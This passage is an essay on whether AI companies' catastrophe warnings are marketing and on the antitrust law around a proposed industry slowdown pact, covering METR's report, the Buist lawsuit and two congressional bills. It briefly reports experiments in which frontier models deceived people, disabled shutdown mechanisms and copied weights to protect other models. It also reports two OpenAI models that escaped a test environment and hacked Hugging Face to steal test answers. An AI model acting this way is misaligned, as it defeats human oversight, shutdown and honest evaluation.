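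Coxon did give up money. The usual account is that he left two months before his equity vested, and *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), repeats it. Goertzel objects that Coxon feared AI before he joined either company, and that Coxon's allies in effective altruism helped orchestrate the publicity. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon walked into a volatile situation with no idea what would follow.

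The history of Coxon's beliefs matters more than who is right about the publicity. If he was already afraid when he took the job, his resignation is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he found something alarming inside. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, defended Coxon against smears. He sensibly treated Coxon as well placed to report what people at the two companies think, but not as an authority on whether humanity would survive. He also told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

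The colleagues who agreed with Coxon add less evidence than the same number of independent warnings would. Four independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would multiply the reader's odds by 625 and raise the probability from 5% to 97%. That is far too large an increase for four people who have worked at the same company and probably read the same arguments. Employees of large companies will also occasionally resign in alarm, however safe the products are. Marks claimed that more senior employees tend to be more worried, which would be stronger evidence if someone could check it. Senior employees usually know more, although they also tend to own more shares.

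### Evidence from the end of 2026

Better evidence came from outside the companies in November, when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026) counted the report among the three big stories of the week in *AI #194*. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

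METR also said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. This counts against the view that the company talks up its technology at every opportunity. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR on much of this. A company about to sell shares also has little reason to object to a report that its research is speeding up.

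Anthropic had already made a similar disclosure to investors. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193* (2026) that its amended filing for the share sale warned it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so a company has some reason to be careful, but lawyers also list every risk they can think of in these documents. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the definition, and that it based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

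The cryptographic discoveries are the clearest case. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. US security agencies had issued a joint statement days earlier. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (2026) that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had also issued one, urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms now in use.

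The British agency's confirmation should count for a lot, because the agency had no shares to sell and good reason to avoid a false alarm. But it confirmed only that AI can help find serious weaknesses in cryptography, and neither the agency nor the two AI companies saw an immediate threat to the public. The discovery and METR's findings are strong evidence that AI companies have something remarkable to sell, which Stoller never denied.

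Even a capable AI system would cause a catastrophe only if it acted against the people in charge of it, or somebody used it to cause mass harm, and everyone else then failed to stop it. A system that can defeat encryption makes that failure easier to imagine but doesn't show that it is likely.

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported in 2026 that, in experiments, seven frontier models had deceived people, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to protect other AI models. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* summarised their results, and the same issue quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying, "we do not see very significant scheming or collusion in models". The alarm came from the university researchers rather than the company employee, contrary to what the marketing argument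 would predict. The experiments don't establish how often models misbehave in ordinary use, or that people would be unable to stop them. Hubinger's 10% is his personal judgement and isn't derived from any measurement.

### If the danger is real

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the lead article in that issue of Transformer, worried about what happens to policy when people who fear catastrophe join a broader campaign against AI companies. He described their concerns as "a very junior partner" in that coalition. His example was a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", a phrase the bill never defined. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

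Hashim was criticising left-wing populists and did not mention Stoller. Dean Ball, quoted in the same issue on left-wing "AI denial", did not mention him either. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and is not a typical safety writer. He suggested that some on the left can't admit AI is world-changing because doing so would upset their view of the tech industry as "vapid and superficial". That doesn't fit Stoller well, since he has called AI a genuine innovation. It also has the same weakness as the marketing argument, because Ball explains why people might like to believe something but not whether it is true.

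Hashim's worry about policy applies more directly to Stoller because of the wheel analogy. Fraud, deception and antitrust law mostly apply after someone has done something wrong, when a court can award damages or restrain a company. Those remedies would be of little use after a catastrophe, so a government that took the possibility seriously would want to test the most capable models before release and have the power to block their release.

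Stoller could support such a rule without changing much of his position. He accepts that lawmakers write rules for particular industries, and the United States already requires approval before a company sells a new drug or runs a nuclear reactor. He wouldn't have to believe Hubinger's figure either. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth means an average of about eight million deaths, and governments regulate much smaller dangers. If Stoller doesn't want AI companies to write the rules, someone else has to, and they will need a view on how dangerous AI is. Stoller's own view on that is hard to find.

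## Should AI companies be exempt from antitrust law so that they can slow down together?

Stoller published his attack on AI executives on 11 September 2026. The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down together. Part of Amodei's plan would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. AI companies then sought an exemption, but Stoller does not seem to have commented on it. He believes ordinary law should govern AI, which counts against an exemption because it would be a special law for AI companies. Other people have made the detailed arguments for and against it.

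### Safety pact or cartel

An agreement between AI companies to slow down has the same form as an agreement between cement makers to cut production, which is a crime. In both, competitors agree to sell less, or later, than competition would force them to. Suppose two AI companies each have a new model that needs six more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers, so both release early, even though each would wait if it could trust the other to. Similarly, two cement makers would both earn more if they cut production, but neither wants to cut alone, so both keep producing and cement stays cheap. In each case, a promise between the rivals would solve their problem.

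A cement cartel's customers get nothing in return for higher prices, while a delay in releasing a dangerous model could protect people who never bought it. But the AI companies would benefit too, which makes a safety pact hard to tell from a cartel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety writer would call that the whole point of coordinating, but an antitrust lawyer would notice that cartels offer their members much the same thing.

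Nicholas Felstead, of the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written about this conflict in the most detail. His paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats coordination among AI companies as a way to make development safer. Appeals to individual companies have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

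### What counts as an agreement

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade covers only agreements, so a company is free to delay a model on its own. Several companies can legally do so at about the same time, which lawyers call parallel conduct, because each may be reacting to the same news or to what the others have done. To prove an agreement, a plaintiff needs further evidence, such as a promise or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that described little beyond parallel conduct by telephone companies.

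But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that they had joined a common plan, even without proof that they had discussed it with one another.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applied these rules to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once the failing model's developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

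Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a lot if the companies sign an agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

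OpenAI's charter shows how easily one company's promise can lead to an agreement with a rival. The company says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement.

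### How a court would judge a pause

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Under that rule, the plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the companies can respond with the agreement's benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

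A pause looks like a limit on output, so the companies would first have to persuade a court not to condemn it outright. They might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit because a sports league can't exist unless rival teams agree on some things. But AI companies have been selling chatbots for years without such an agreement.

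Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Competitive bidding did not lead to widespread bridge failures, which is some reason to be wary when an industry says that competition would make it unsafe. But engineers worked under licensing laws and building codes, and frontier AI has far fewer rules of this kind.

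Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. His more practical point is that a company's lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so if a slowdown had cost 30 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $1.8 billion instead of $600 million. The fear of years in court can stop a company from joining an agreement that it could have defended successfully.

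### From the July statement to the lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two OpenAI models had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Courts have long protected competitors who lobby the government together, so the statement was fairly safe legally.

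Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. The Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors worried him, and he thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

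Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, so that step raises no antitrust problem. The second step is more difficult. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public that day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the race depends on, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

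On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

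The exchange looks a little like the letter in the cinema case, but the distributors in that case adopted specific terms. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed the idea of slowing down, which is different from promising to delay a particular model. The subscribers would also have to show they had lost something, and six days after the essay it was hard to name a product they would otherwise have had. Lehane's statement probably helps the subscribers more, because several weeks of joint work could have produced actual terms. A ruling on the complaint is hard to find.

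The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking Congress for an exemption. They don't deny the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if safety were left to private agreements between powerful companies. So a person can oppose a private pact without sharing Stoller's doubts about catastrophic risk.

The broad exemption the companies sought seems to go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360 reported that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley, some of whose policies Stoller has backed, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

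### Who would gain from a truce

Cory Doctorow argues that the companies might want a pact even if their products were harmless. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he says that no AI company can recover what it spends on a model, because customers leave as soon as a rival releases a better one. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change chatbots "with the click of a mouse". The companies could solve this problem only by agreeing to stop competing, which he calls "incredibly, fantastically illegal" unless the government permits it. He had made a similar argument two days earlier in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), writing, "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition."

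This fits Stoller's own suspicion that the companies were losing money. The motive is plausible, but Doctorow acknowledges a large problem with the pact as a business plan. Chinese models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the American ones. If the pact lasted much longer than that, the American companies would lose their lead unless the US government also kept Chinese models out. Doctorow thinks the companies would like that protection too.

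Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed a slowdown. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that other critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others were trying to catch up.

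Whether they are right depends on the kind of limit. A cap on model capability would give smaller companies time to reach it, while a limit on how fast each company may improve would keep the companies in the same order. Amodei proposed limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which sounds more like a limit on speed. Smaller companies might still catch up under such a limit if outside evaluators could clear them to go faster and they could afford the evaluations.

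### Exemptions, guidance and mandates

A broad exemption would remove most of the legal risk. Companies could set limits, check on one another and punish cheating without fearing another suit like *Buist*. But they would still be setting the limits themselves, which Karpf objects to. Customers would also have little recourse if talks about dangerous models turned into talks about prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they want safety talks to go ahead under some structure until the federal government shows better leadership.

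A safe harbour is narrower, because it protects only conduct that meets set conditions. Congress has made some before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats.

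Two proposals from the summer of 2026 borrow from the cybersecurity law. One is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. It would let companies agree to delay training or releasing AI if they first notified the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce security risks, which include loss of human control.

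That test is demanding for companies that might save billions by slowing down, and they would learn whether they had passed it only after somebody sued. The bill would therefore reduce the fear of litigation without ending it. It also falls short of Felstead's conditions. The companies have to give notice but don't need approval, and the slowdown has no expiry date. The notice also stays secret, so a small competitor might never see the terms of an agreement that affected it.

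The other proposal is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June. Its safeguards for competition are stronger than the Senate bill's. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could seek to stop companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the Senate bill, if the companies had met their burden of proof, showing harm to competition would not be enough for the government to get an injunction. It would have to show that the companies' agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. An antimonopolist who had to accept one of the two proposals should prefer Latta's.

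Google endorsed the Senate bill in a release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), praising its rules for sharing information about threats and working on standards. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As of September, Congress had still enacted nothing, according to the *Buist* complaint.

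Keeping existing law and improving the guidance on it would suit Stoller's general approach best. The two antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into the subject. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, which the department gives in a business review letter. These reviews often take months, according to Just Security, and a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

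Guidance could still make routine cooperation easier. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 without an exemption, and Felstead suspects that legal worries kept them from including unreleased ones. Guidance avoids the cartel objection because it gives companies no new permission to restrict output. But it would do little to slow the race, because a company can share its test results and still release first.

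If the government required a slowdown, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and imagines a statute that makes developers stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Elected officials would set the pace, which answers Karpf's objection. Companies would still lobby over where to put the thresholds, and a national law would not bind Chinese developers. Felstead doubts that Congress will act soon.

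The government has already slowed some releases without a new statute. In mid-2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Neither company needed an antitrust exemption to comply, but Nolan reported that the administration was following few rules and offering little transparency when it restricted models.
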